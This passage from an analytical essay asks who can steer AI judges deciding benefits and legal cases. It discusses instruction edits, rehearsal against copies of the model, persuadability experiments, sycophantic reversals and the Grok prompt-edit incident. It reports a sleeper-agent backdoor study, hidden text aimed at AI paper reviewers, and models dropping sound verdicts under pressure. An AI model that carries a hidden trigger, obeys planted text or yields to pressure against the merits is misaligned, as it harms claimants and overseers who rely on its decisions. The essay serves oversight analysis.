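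McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, came fairly close to this argument. He wrote that when someone such as the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, he would criticise the assumptions and not rationality itself. The assumptions might be bad data or, worse, something built into the program. So he blamed the people who supply the inputs. But correcting a bad assumption takes someone who can see it and has the authority to change it, and he didn't discuss who that would be.

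In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) asked who would use speech recognition, and expected large organisations such as governments to use it for snooping. His example of a task computers should not do was psychotherapy. He saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer could become, but thought its intelligence would always be alien in some human affairs because it learns from different experience. McCarthy replied that people who are both deaf and blind also have very different experience, yet develop surprisingly similar views of the world. When Weizenbaum called his book an attack on "the dogmatic coupling of reason to power", McCarthy answered that he didn't understand the phrase.

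Benjamin Kuipers, also at MIT, had sent McCarthy a calmer version of Weizenbaum's concerns a month earlier. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer, and thought this made a computer unsuitable as a judge on technical rather than moral grounds. His prediction of a gulf looks weaker now that language models learn from what people write. He also insisted that a human is responsible for any act of a machine, at least until someone knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility.

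### The premises

D'Amato imagined his computer judge in order to ask whether a society can have the rule of law rather than the rule of persons. Judges are good at rationalising the results they prefer, so it is hard to tell whether the law dictated a decision or the judge did. A computer seems to take the person out. According to the steering argument, persons still rule, but they do it by supplying what the computer works from. The argument has four premises:

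1. The output depends on the system's training, its instructions and the record of the case.
2. Particular people supply each of these.
3. Those people can learn how the output responds to what they supply.
4. The machine has no independent standing from which to resist them.

The conclusion is that the people who can talk to the machine hold the decision. As it stands, this is too loose. Marta Lind talks to the machine when she writes it a letter about her brother and the sofa, but she doesn't hold the decision about her own benefit.

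A more exact version measures how far each person could move the result while everyone else's contribution stays the same. Let *A* stand for a decision in Lind's favour. With the record *r* and the weights *θ* fixed, the operator's hold on her case is

*H* = max over *s* of *p*(*A* | *s*, *r*; *θ*) − min over *s* of *p*(*A* | *s*, *r*; *θ*)

where *s* ranges over all the instructions the operator could realistically write. Suppose Lind wins with probability 0.9 if the instructions tell the model to count nights, and 0.1 if they tell it to presume residence from a registered car. The operator's hold is then 0.8. If Lind's best honest letter raises her chance from 0.5 to 0.6 compared with her worst one, her hold is 0.1. It could be smaller still under the instruction about the car, because one person's choice can leave the others with nothing to influence.

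### Who supplies what the output depends on

It is hard to dispute that a machine's decision depends on its training, instructions and record. Weizenbaum thought "judgment" was the wrong word for what a computer does, because its decision would be a calculation with only one possible outcome. A language model has several possible outcomes, but the weights, instructions and record together fix the probability of each. A human judge's decision also depends on her training, the law and the file, but other things influence it too, such as a case she remembers from years ago or a conversation with her sister. Nobody could list all these influences, let alone supply them. Training, instructions and record are the only influences on the machine's decision, though if the system searches a database while it works, whoever maintains the database also supplies part of the record.

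Weizenbaum's own chatbot of the 1960s, ELIZA, illustrates how much the person who writes the instructions can settle in advance. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) describes how ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords and turned it into a reply. The keywords and rules were in a separate script, so the same program could discuss baseball if someone loaded a different one. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist and ranked "everybody" above "I", so a user who typed both words might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". The script's author had decided which part of the sentence mattered before the user typed it. Someone who writes an instruction ranking a car registration above a lease likewise decides in advance which counts for more in Lind's case, though a language model follows its instructions less rigidly than ELIZA followed its script.

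The premise is weaker for training, since the people who train a model rarely have benefits claims in mind. Berry quotes a 1972 article in which Weizenbaum warned that no human would be responsible any longer for "what the machine says", which would leave nobody a basis for challenging it. That fear is compatible with the steering argument, in which somebody others can't see is behind the decision. For example, an official may notice that training has unintentionally biased the model against handwritten letters, and find the bias useful. From then on, her choice to leave it alone is a form of steering.

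### Learning what moves the output

A person who can change the instructions but doesn't know what the change will do has little control. Lawyers learn a human judge's habits slowly, over years of appearing before her, and they can't ask her to decide the same case again with a different opening paragraph.

A law firm with access to the model a court uses could test 500 versions of a letter overnight and file the one that won most often. These tests would be less reliable if the court kept its instructions secret or used a different version of the model, and in some cases a document may decide the outcome however the letter is phrased. Researchers have begun to measure how far argument moves a verdict when the merits stay the same.

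The operator can learn much more, because it has the instructions and the old files. Suppose an official reruns 2,000 past claims with one line of the instructions changed, and 100 of them go from approval to refusal while none goes the other way. She knows that the change would lower the approval rate by about 5 points, with a standard error of about half a point. She could test ten wordings in an afternoon and keep the one that brings spending closest to the budget.

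Research on bail shows how much the choice of an algorithm's goal can matter. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* reports simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained an algorithm on data about 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. It predicted who would miss a court date or be arrested again. When the researchers set it to jail the same share of defendants as the judges had, but to release defendants of every race at the same rate, missed court dates and re-arrests fell by 23%. When they instead set it to keep the crime rate the same as under the judges' decisions, it jailed 40.8% fewer African Americans and 44.6% fewer Hispanics than the judges had.

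An algorithm can meet numerical targets like these far more exactly than a language model can follow a written instruction. Both settings did better than the judges, so this kind of steering can do a lot of good. But different people would have gone to jail under each setting, and whoever picked one would have known the totals in advance. *Challenges* counts this as a gain for democracy, because voters could see the trade-offs and argue about them. That seems right where the government publishes the options. Otherwise, the official who ran the simulations can choose a setting knowing effects that voters can't see.

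### Standing to resist

The government typically cannot cut a judge's salary or easily remove her from her post. If a minister calls her about a case, she can refuse to discuss it, report him, or describe the call in her judgment. A benefits officer has much less protection, but she can ask for the order in writing, tell her union, or go to a journalist.

A language model has none of these protections, though the usual threats and bribes don't work on it either. Developers train models to refuse some requests, but an operator can start a new session and rephrase a refused request, and the model won't remember the first attempt. A human official who had refused the first request would be suspicious of the second. The refusals also give no protection against the developer, who controls the training.

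Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi gives a different reason for doubting that a machine could resist being steered. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, he argues that even an AI that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be relying on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than the kind of rationale that a valid decision needs. This is close to Weizenbaum's complaint about unacceptable bases. If Afrouzi is right, someone could change the result by changing the pattern without changing the merits of the case. But that last step is an empirical claim, since a model that relies on correlations could still be less affected by irrelevant changes of wording than a tired judge is.

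Paar (2026), a public law researcher at the University of Graz, sees "insurmountable structural incompatibilities" between AI and judicial decision-making, and expects that attempts to make AI good enough through continual adjustment will fail. As a claim about steering, "insurmountable" is too strong. Legislators and constitution-writers helped make human judges independent by protecting their salaries and posts, and they could likewise put a model's weights and instructions under a body that no minister can command. But the people on that body would then have that independence and much of the power over the decisions. This arrangement therefore supports the steering argument's conclusion, while offering a way to live with it.

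A government might also gain control openly, through legislation. *Challenges* predicts that machine judges would lack democratic legitimacy and that legislatures would respond by writing increasingly specific rules that leave the machines little discretion. Voters who disliked a ruling would blame the legislature for a bad law or a poor choice of system, and even a government that believed in judicial independence might give in to them. Legislating in public is a legitimate way to instruct a court, but it becomes dangerous when a majority uses it against people whom independent judges would have protected.

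Michaels, another scholar whom *Challenges* discusses, worries that fewer people would notice abuses of power if machines replaced judges. He expects that the community of lawyers and law professors would shrink and the public response to abuses would weaken. *Challenges* replies that attention might move from individual cases to the making of laws. That could improve the laws, but a badly worded instruction does its damage in individual cases, and people who had stopped reading those cases would probably miss the damage.

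### People can be steered too

Bribes, friends and false witnesses can sway human judges, and governments also steer decisions by choosing who makes them. When a physics magazine had McCarthy review Weizenbaum's book, Greenberger (1977) protested in *Book-review complaint* that the book severely criticised McCarthy's own work and that readers deserved a knowledgeable but uninvolved reviewer. The same objection applies to an agency that picks and instructs the model that rules on complaints against it, and to one that promotes its most obliging officers.

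The steering argument therefore depends on what changes when a machine takes over, and the largest change is that one system decides every case. Suppose an agency has 400 officers, and each is typically too strict or too lenient by about 5 percentage points. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the agency's overall rate is typically wrong by 5/√400, or 0.25 points. On 200,000 claims that is 500 decisions. A single system with the same 5-point error has no other errors to offset it, so it gets 10,000 wrong, even if nobody has corrupted it. The difference would be smaller in practice, because real officers share training and targets, so their errors cancel less.

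Using a model also changes how privately someone can try to influence a decision. A lawyer who wants to test an argument on a judge has to approach the judge, who may object, but can test it on a copy of the model without approaching anyone. A bribed judge can confess and an official who receives an improper call can testify, but a model that receives an improper instruction will not report it. Software can record who changed which line and when more reliably than a person could remember it, but only if logging is switched on and the person who made the change cannot delete the log.

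### Moving 10,000 claims

Suppose this agency decides 200,000 housing claims a year and approves 60% of them. Each of its 400 officers decides 500 claims. A senior official wants to save money without changing the law, and aims for an approval rate of 55%, which means refusing 10,000 more people.

He could do this through the officers. If all 400 cooperate, each has to refuse only 25 more claims a year, about one a fortnight, and no individual officer's figures will look odd. But 400 people will know. If he recruits only 40, each must refuse 250 more, and their approval rates will fall from 60% to 10%, which any supervisor would notice. If each person he approaches independently has a 1% chance of reporting him, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

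| Who has to cooperate | Extra refusals each | Approval rate in their cases | Chance that someone reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 officers | 25 | 55% | 98% |
| 100 officers | 100 | 40% | 63% |
| 40 officers | 250 | 10% | 33% |
| 1 editor of the instructions | 10,000 | 55% | 1% |

If a model makes the decisions, he needs one person who can edit its instructions. The instruction about registered vehicles might originally have been to treat the other adult as living there "unless the evidence suggests otherwise". The editor changes this to "unless the claimant proves otherwise", tests it on old claims, adjusts it and saves the file. Each refused claimant then gets a polite letter with reasons specific to her case. Lind's letter would cite the car and her failure to prove where her brother sleeps, but she could not tell from it that she would have won the month before.

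The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the machine and the officers, because the official could also have sent all 400 officers a memo. Governments routinely change the practice of large offices this way, and most officers comply. But 400 people have to read the memo and understand it. Some will ask whether it is legal, some will apply it half-heartedly, and one may send it to a newspaper. A machine can apply the new instruction to the next claim without any of this.

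The edit would also show in the approval rate. The agency decides nearly 17,000 claims a month, so the rate should vary by chance with a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. A sudden fall of 5 points would be obvious to anyone who followed the monthly figures. An editor could instead spread the change over a year, at about 0.4 points a month. Each step would be hard to tell from noise, and although the total fall would still be visible, the ministry could blame it on weaker claims. But if an investigator obtained the old and new instructions, she could rerun the refused claims and identify the people the edit had harmed.

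### Open argument and private contact

Influencing a decision is not wrong in itself. Daily Journal's *Algorithms and the persuadable judge* imagines a self-taught program that is right 95% of the time and asks why people might still prefer a human who is no more likely to be right. It suggests that they prefer the human because they think they can affect the result. Everyone wants to argue that their own case is unusual, and on this view, feeling able to influence the court is nearly central to due process. A system that nobody could steer would be useless to Lind, because nothing she wrote would make a difference.

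Courts already distinguish acceptable influence on a judge from unacceptable influence. Codes of judicial conduct generally forbid ex parte communication, which is contact with a decision-maker about a case without the other side's knowledge. The rule applies even if the whole message is true. It mainly protects the other side's chance to answer, since an accurate statement can mislead a judge who doesn't hear the explanation for it. The landlord may honestly report that he sees the brother "all the time". If Lind gets a copy of the email, she can reply that the landlord only visits the building on the two days when her brother is there.

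Applied to a machine, the rule allows anything that goes into a record both sides can read, as long as each has time to respond. It forbids one side from hiding a sentence in a document where the model will read it but a person won't. General instructions are harder to classify because the rule concerns contact about a particular case. An instruction that applies to everyone looks more like a regulation, which is acceptable if someone with the authority to make it has published it.

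But in Lind's dispute the agency is also her opponent. It wants the cut upheld, and it writes standing instructions that the decision-maker reads in her case and she never sees. In substance this is very close to an ex parte communication, even if the instructions don't name her. Human officers in the same agency also work from internal guidance, so the problem isn't new, but Lind could at least ask an officer what guidance they had followed. A model asked the same question may give a wrong answer, or the agency may have told it not to answer.

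The rule does not cover rehearsal. A firm that tests 500 letters on a copy of the model files only one, in the open, and the other side can answer it. Lawyers have long practised on colleagues and mock juries, but they could not practise on the judge, because she would know what they were doing and would have to tell the other side. A copy of the model works as well for practice as the one deciding the case, and it retains nothing afterwards. If both sides had the same access, the advantage might cancel out, but Lind is unlikely to run these tests.

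### Refusing an unlawful order

So far the official in the example has wanted to save money. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers leaders who want to seize power. Such leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse an order they think is unlawful. If machines do the work instead, the leaders may no longer need anyone's consent. This is a reason to keep people in government even if they are slower and less consistent than a model, because each of them can refuse.

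The strength of this argument depends on the order. Officers might well refuse to stop benefits for everyone who voted for the opposition, but they would be much less likely to refuse to apply a new burden of proof, which many would regard as a technical matter for the lawyers. People have also carried out terrible orders in large numbers, so the human check is unreliable even when an order is obviously wrong. But not every official has to refuse, since a few refusals can slow a plan down or make it public.

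O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) respond in *Law-Following AI* that developers could build AI agents to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, even from the person or office they work for. Such an agent might be better than a human official in some ways, because it would have no pension to lose by refusing. If it refused reliably, the official giving the order also could not get it carried out by turning to a more compliant colleague.

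The model would still have to work out what the law is from its training, its instructions and the record. An operator who wants an unlawful result can write instructions that make it appear lawful, for instance by citing a legal opinion from the ministry's own lawyers. In most cases, the model would be right to take such opinions seriously. If it never deferred to them, it would override an elected government whenever it misread a statute, and the people who trained it would have gained the power the official lost. The proposal is therefore most convincing for orders that are illegal on any reading. It helps much less with a line like "unless the claimant proves otherwise", whose legality a court might take a year to settle.

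It also matters who trains the model to recognise an unlawful order. If the agency can retrain the model or replace it with a more obedient one, the refusals will last only as long as the agency tolerates them. They would protect Lind only if someone who doesn't answer to the agency held the power to change them.

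## The parties: how far argument moves the verdict

The parties normally can't change a model's training or instructions, so they can influence it only through the record, and much of what they add to the record is argument. Arguing is legitimate, but the verdict may depend too much on how well each side writes.

### Hearing both sides

Courts have long required a decision-maker to hear both sides before deciding. The rule is fair to the person affected and makes a right answer more likely, which was part of its purpose in its classical form. Both reasons require that the parties' arguments be able to change the decision. An officer who decides to cut Lind's benefit before opening her letter denies her a fair hearing even if the officer reads every word, because nothing in it could have changed the result.

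A judge who always agrees with the more skilful lawyer lets the lawyers choose the result. The legal philosopher Amalia Amaya writes that a good judge avoids "floppiness and fleetingness" as well as "rigidity and stubbornness". How far argument should move a judge depends on the question. If a statute plainly settles a case, even a brilliant argument for the wrong side should not change the result. If experienced judges disagree on the question, a good argument may properly decide it, and nobody can check the result against a known right answer.

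Persuadability is how much a decision depends on who argued the case when the merits stay the same. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured it in language models using hard legal questions.

### Four advocates and twenty judges

To find hard questions, Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. They used a language model's summary of each case, with three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

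Four other models then acted as advocates: GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their instructions were to be honest and faithful to the facts, and to use no more than 300 words per argument. Each wrote five arguments for each side of every case knowing only the facts and the central legal question, then five more per side after also reading a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. Each advocate produced 300 arguments, for a total of 1,200.

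The judges were 20 configurations of large and small models. Most models appeared twice, once with more step-by-step reasoning before the answer and once with less. In each of the 24,000 trials, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and had to name the party that should win. Two different advocates wrote the arguments, which were placed in random order.

The design works because Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random. GPT-5.1 argued for the stronger side about as often as for the weaker one, so if a judge ignored the arguments, GPT-5.1 would win about half the time. Any large departure from half has to come from the arguments. For a pair of advocates, the judge's pairwise persuadability is

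*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won against the other, and *n* is the number of trials between them. Suppose one advocate wins 105 trials out of 116 and the other wins 11. The difference is 94, and 94 divided by 232 is 0.405. Adding 0.5 gives the better advocate's win rate, which is 90.5%. The measure runs from 0, where the two advocates do equally well, to 0.5, where one of them always wins.

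Even a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 on average, because each pair of advocates met only about 100 times before each judge in each version of the test. Small differences between judges therefore mean little.

### How often the better advocate won

Every judge was persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Depending on the judge, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the better one won 58% to 70% of the time.

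The widest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, which the same company released about eighteen months apart. A similar gap could arise outside a laboratory if Lind wrote her letter with an old free chatbot and the agency's lawyers used a new one. Before some of these judges, that difference alone would decide most close cases.

The large commercial models were among the harder ones to sway. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 66% to 79% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 was the judge, and 83% to 91% of the time when the judge was a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can run them on their own machines, and Suttle and Lillis expect users of legal decision tools to prefer such models, partly for security. A court that chose its model for that reason could unintentionally end up with a judge that is easier to persuade.

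The case itself also affected the verdict, even for the models that argument moved most. Each of the large commercial models significantly favoured one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, whoever argued for it. These cases had divided appellate judges, and skill probably matters less in a routine claim with a clear answer. Lind's dispute over the words "normally lives" is closer to the hard cases than most housing claims are.

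### When a low score is a bad sign

The least persuadable judge was GPT-5 nano, a small model set to reason as little as possible. Its low score may reflect independence, but it could also mean that the judge can't tell a good argument from a bad one, so both advocates win about equally often regardless of how well they argue.

Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to separate the two explanations. In the first, they repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. In the second, they asked each judge to decide a case with no arguments, then to decide it again with a single argument for the side it had rejected.

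| Judge | Strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest | Result changed when the order was reversed | Result changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 66–67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–75% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68–72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90–91% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63–67% | 58% | 82% |

The first three rows show the versions with more reasoning. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during the research, so the last two columns use Gemini 3.1 Pro instead.

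GPT-5 nano changed its result in 58% of trials when only the order of the arguments changed, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip. It also changed its answer 82% of the time when given only the opposing argument. Its low persuadability score therefore reflects an inability to compare arguments. The large commercial models mostly kept their first answer when given only the opposing argument, which suggests that their answers rested on an assessment of the case. An agency that tested models only with pairs of opposing arguments could easily mistake the worst model for the one least swayed by argument.

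Across all 20 configurations, reversing the order changed the result in 11% to 58% of trials. Eight judges had a consistent bias, three towards the party named first and five towards the party named second. The other changes followed no simple pattern.

Some of those changes may be due to chance rather than order. With no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in a case 92% of the time. Two runs of such a model can disagree by chance in up to about 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which is more than the 11% that changed after the reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs should disagree in at most 6% of cases, but 18% changed after the reversal, which chance doesn't explain well. Lind can't control whether the software puts her letter before or after the investigator's note, and no rule of law makes the order relevant.

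### Substance or style

Whether persuadability is a fault depends on what persuades the judge. If the agency's lawyer wins by pointing out a precedent the judge had missed, the decision is probably better for it. Lind is still worse off for not having a lawyer, but a careful judge could make up for that by looking for the points she failed to raise. If the lawyer wins by sounding more authoritative, the judge has learned nothing from the argument.

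Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that the substance of the arguments affects the verdict. They had each of two advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, argue against a copy of itself before four judges. Only one copy knew what the real lawyers had argued. That copy won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%, but only the 68% result was statistically significant on its own.

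The judges were also more persuadable on the American cases than on the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. There would be little reason for this difference if only style mattered. Language models seem to have learned more American law than Irish law, presumably because their training data contains more of it, so the result suggests that legal knowledge helped the judges recognise the better legal argument. However, the differences between the three jurisdictions were significant in only 13 of the 40 comparisons, and with five cases from each country, an unusual case or two could account for much of the pattern.

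Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, found that better argument can make a judgment better or worse. They simulated Chinese civil trials in which models played the judge, the plaintiff and the defendant. Kimi K2.5 played the judge and also scored its own judgments by how close they were to the real court's decisions. Across 30 cases, the average score was 5.47. It rose to 5.82 with a stronger plaintiff and fell to 4.91 with a stronger defendant. Chen and colleagues think a clear plaintiff helps the judge see what the claim is and who might be liable. The scores don't show how often either side won, but a defendant who argues well seems to have moved these judgments further from the real ones.

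Four configurations of Alibaba's Qwen models favoured the side that made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. A lawyer who knew which model the court used could add or remove points to suit it, at no cost and without improving the brief. Arguments that relied mainly on a law's purpose did worse than those that relied mainly on its text. This may not reflect a bias in the judges, since lawyers tend to rely on purpose when the text is against them.

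Emotional appeals are less predictable. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a test of simulated jurors in criminal cases, found that the jurors' early impressions were hard to shift and that a defendant's emotional statement could hurt as well as help. The jurors saw only text, so the test did not measure the effect of tears or tone of voice, which a real jury would notice.

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and to pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. But neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, although the models consistently found it the least persuasive. The models were apparently responding to something the graduates didn't notice or didn't value. The comparison is weak because the graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180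 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by guessing.

Some people already try to exploit the difference between human and machine readers by hiding text addressed to AI reviewers in the academic papers they submit.

### What is known about human judges

Win rates of 63% to 90% don't show that models are worse than judges, because nobody seems to have measured judges in the same way. Suttle and Lillis leave a comparison with senior lawyers and judges to future research.

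Human decisions vary with more than the law. In Posner and Saran's first comparison, for example, federal judges' decisions varied with whether the defendant was sympathetic. The nearest evidence on argument comes from the US Supreme Court, where Justice Harry Blackmun graded the lawyers who appeared before him. *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs, 2006) compared his grades with the justices' votes. According to the abstract, as quoted in the Washington Monthly, the probability that a justice voted for a side rose "dramatically" if its lawyer argued better. SCOTUSblog reports that the comparison took account of ideology. However, lawyers were not assigned to sides at random, and a lawyer with a better case may find it easier to earn a good grade.

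Philadelphia randomly assigned public defenders to one in five murder defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer. The court appointed private lawyers for the rest. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) found that, compared with the appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19% and the probability of a life sentence by 62%. These effects cover everything a lawyer does, including finding witnesses and negotiating pleas, so they can't isolate the effect of argument on a judge.

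The human evidence therefore shows that the quality of a person's lawyer can also affect the result when people decide, so this objection doesn't apply only to machine judges. It doesn't show whether people or machines are easier to persuade. Lind's case would have to be compared with a benefits officer's decision, and the evidence comes from Supreme Court justices and Philadelphia murder trials, which are very different settings.

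### Arguing with a judge that has decided

A party who loses before a human judge can sometimes ask the judge to reconsider, usually in writing and with notice to the other side. With a language model, anyone who can type a reply will get an answer. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, June 2026) tested what happens when someone presses a model after it has given its verdict.

Dutta and Moharir had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Repeating the question changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the models to reconsider changed none. They then challenged each verdict in favour of the rejected answer, by expressing doubt, by claiming that outside experts disagreed, or by giving reasons. The models reversed 49% of their verdicts. The claim about experts was the most effective challenge, reversing 74%, although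 it contained no information about the answers. Where Dutta and Moharir knew which answer people preferred, 64% of the reversals were away from that answer.

In a second test, the challenge named one of the two answers regardless of the model's first verdict, so it supported the model about half the time. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the challenge did not steer the models towards the named answer, since their final verdicts matched it no more often than after the neutral request. The figures imply that about half of the reversals were away from an answer the challenge had supported.

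That distinction matters less in court than in the experiment. When a case has only two possible results, any reversal is a win for the party who has just lost, so they don't need to steer the model. The party who has won has no reason to argue further. The important thing is then who gets to reply. In a benefits office, a caseworker may have the draft open in a chat window, while Lind first learns of the decision when the letter arrives.

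Both judges in this experiment are old models, and they compared chatbot answers rather than deciding legal cases. Suttle and Lillis ran a similar test with newer models and real legal disputes. They showed each judge its own earlier decision followed by an argument for the other side. GPT-5.1 changed its decision 6% to 11% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10% to 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 55% to 66% of the time, but the same arguments moved it only 11% to 18% of the time when the conversation didn't include its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training a model to be helpful. The problem largely disappears when both parties argue in the same prompt, instead of one addressing the model alone, because there is no single user to agree with.

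### Rehearsing on the judge

A party can also test its case on the model before filing anything. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator that uses the same reasoning and analysis as its AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards for human arbitrators to review before the Association issues them (Ambrogi, 2026). One party uploads the claims, evidence and arguments for both sides, corrects the software's summary of the issues if necessary, and receives a simulated decision. The decision is not binding, and no human arbitrator is involved.

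The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* page describes the tool as a way to assess a case before filing, and lists testing strategies among its uses. A company that learns it will probably lose may settle, which saves both sides money. But one party can run a simulation without the other's knowledge or consent. Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* contrasts the simulator with SCC Express, a service in which both parties agree to put their cases to a human expert, who gives an assessment within 21 days. It warns that a richer party could use a simulated decision to press the other into a bad settlement. The user also supplies the opponent's arguments, and could make them weak.

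Rehearsal can do more than predict a result. Suppose Lind's dispute is evenly balanced, and the agency's lawyer asks a chatbot for 20 drafts of the agency's submission. All of them are honest and make the same points, but some happen to suit the judge model better than others. Their chances of winning follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of *N* drafts then has an expected chance of

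50% + 10*e*ₙ points

where *e*ₙ is the expected value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 drafts this is 1.87, so the best draft wins about 69% of the time. The agency has gained 19 points without finding a new fact or a new legal argument.

The lawyer has to estimate these chances by running the judge model on each draft. With 100 runs per draft, each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so she will sometimes pick the wrong draft, and her choice will win about 67% of the time on average. With 10 runs per draft, that falls to about 60%. Reaching the 67% rate takes 2,000 runs in total, which software can do easily.

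If Lind can rehearse too, the simplest assumption is that her gain cancels the agency's, point for point.

| Drafts the agency tests | Drafts Lind tests | Agency's chance | Lind's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 | 5 | 69% | 31% |

Rehearsal by both sides even has an advantage, because it makes the result depend less on lucky wording. If each side files a single untested draft, chance differences in wording give the result a standard deviation of about 14 points. If each files the best of 20 drafts, this falls to about 7, because the best drafts vary less in quality than random ones. However, both sides will have tailored their submissions to one particular model, and a person who later reads the file may find them no clearer.

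The 10-point spread is an assumption. Suttle and Lillis measured differences between advocates, not between one advocate's drafts, though the gaps they found make a spread of this size plausible for close cases. A spread that large can't hold in one-sided cases. If the lease and three witnesses put Lind's brother in another town, no choice of wording should make her lose anywhere near 19 points. Rehearsal helps most when the merits are nearly equal, which is also when a judge most needs to rely on what the parties tell her.

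The agency would also gain more than Lind from the same work, because it argues thousands of similar cases and can reuse a successful wording as a template, while she has one dispute and will probably never have another. The last row of the table shows another problem with equal access as a remedy. Both sides have the same tool, but the agency tests 500 drafts and Lind tests 5, which leaves her chance no better than if she had not rehearsed at all and the agency had tested 20.

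## Those who build, run and instruct the system

When the benefits agency tests 500 drafts against Lind, it acts as a party, and its best draft still has to compete with her letter. As the operator, it can influence decisions more easily by choosing a model that a supplier has already trained, writing the instructions and deciding which documents the model reads. Each of these choices affects every claim the agency decides, including those of people who never dispute anything.

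### One choice, thousands of decisions

An agency that wants a model to decide as its officers do may train it further on their old decisions, and someone has to choose which ones. Suppose the officers approved 66% of claims until 2022 and 55% afterwards, when a new director told them to be stricter. A model trained on the later files will probably learn the stricter practice, even if its instructions don't mention strictness. The official who chose the files can truthfully say she used the most recent ones.

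A developer could also train a model to behave differently in rare circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Further training meant to make the models safe did not reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers created the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows only that such training is possible. If the trigger were a company's name, an auditor who didn't know which company could test thousands of files without triggering the behaviour.

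The choice of model can change results even if every candidate works well and none has been rigged. Suppose five models pass an agency's quality tests, and their approval rates on old claims are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest of five such draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the strictest model would approve about 55%. On 200,000 claims a year, it would refuse about 9,300 more than an average model would. The official who wanted 10,000 more refusals could get nearly all of them by buying the strictest model, and the purchase records would show that the model had passed every test.

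The operator also decides what the model reads. Long files cost more to process, so a system may send the model only the first pages, or only passages picked by a search program. If Lind's lease is the ninth attachment and the software sends the first six, the model will decide without seeing it. If her letter mentions the lease, the model will have only her word that it exists.

### An unauthorised edit at xAI

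In May 2025, one edit to a chatbot's instructions changed its answers to large numbers of people. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

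Users noticed quickly because the answers were absurd, such as a reply about South African farmers to a question about baseball. Lind could not tell from her refusal letter that anything had gone wrong. The Grok incident is good evidence that one person can change a system's answers for everyone, but weak evidence that people would notice a subtler change.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

A review of contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to veterans, combined several of these problems. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and described it in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, had no experience in health care or government. He wrote the instructions for a language model to label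 each contract "munchable", meaning that the department could drop it, or not munchable.

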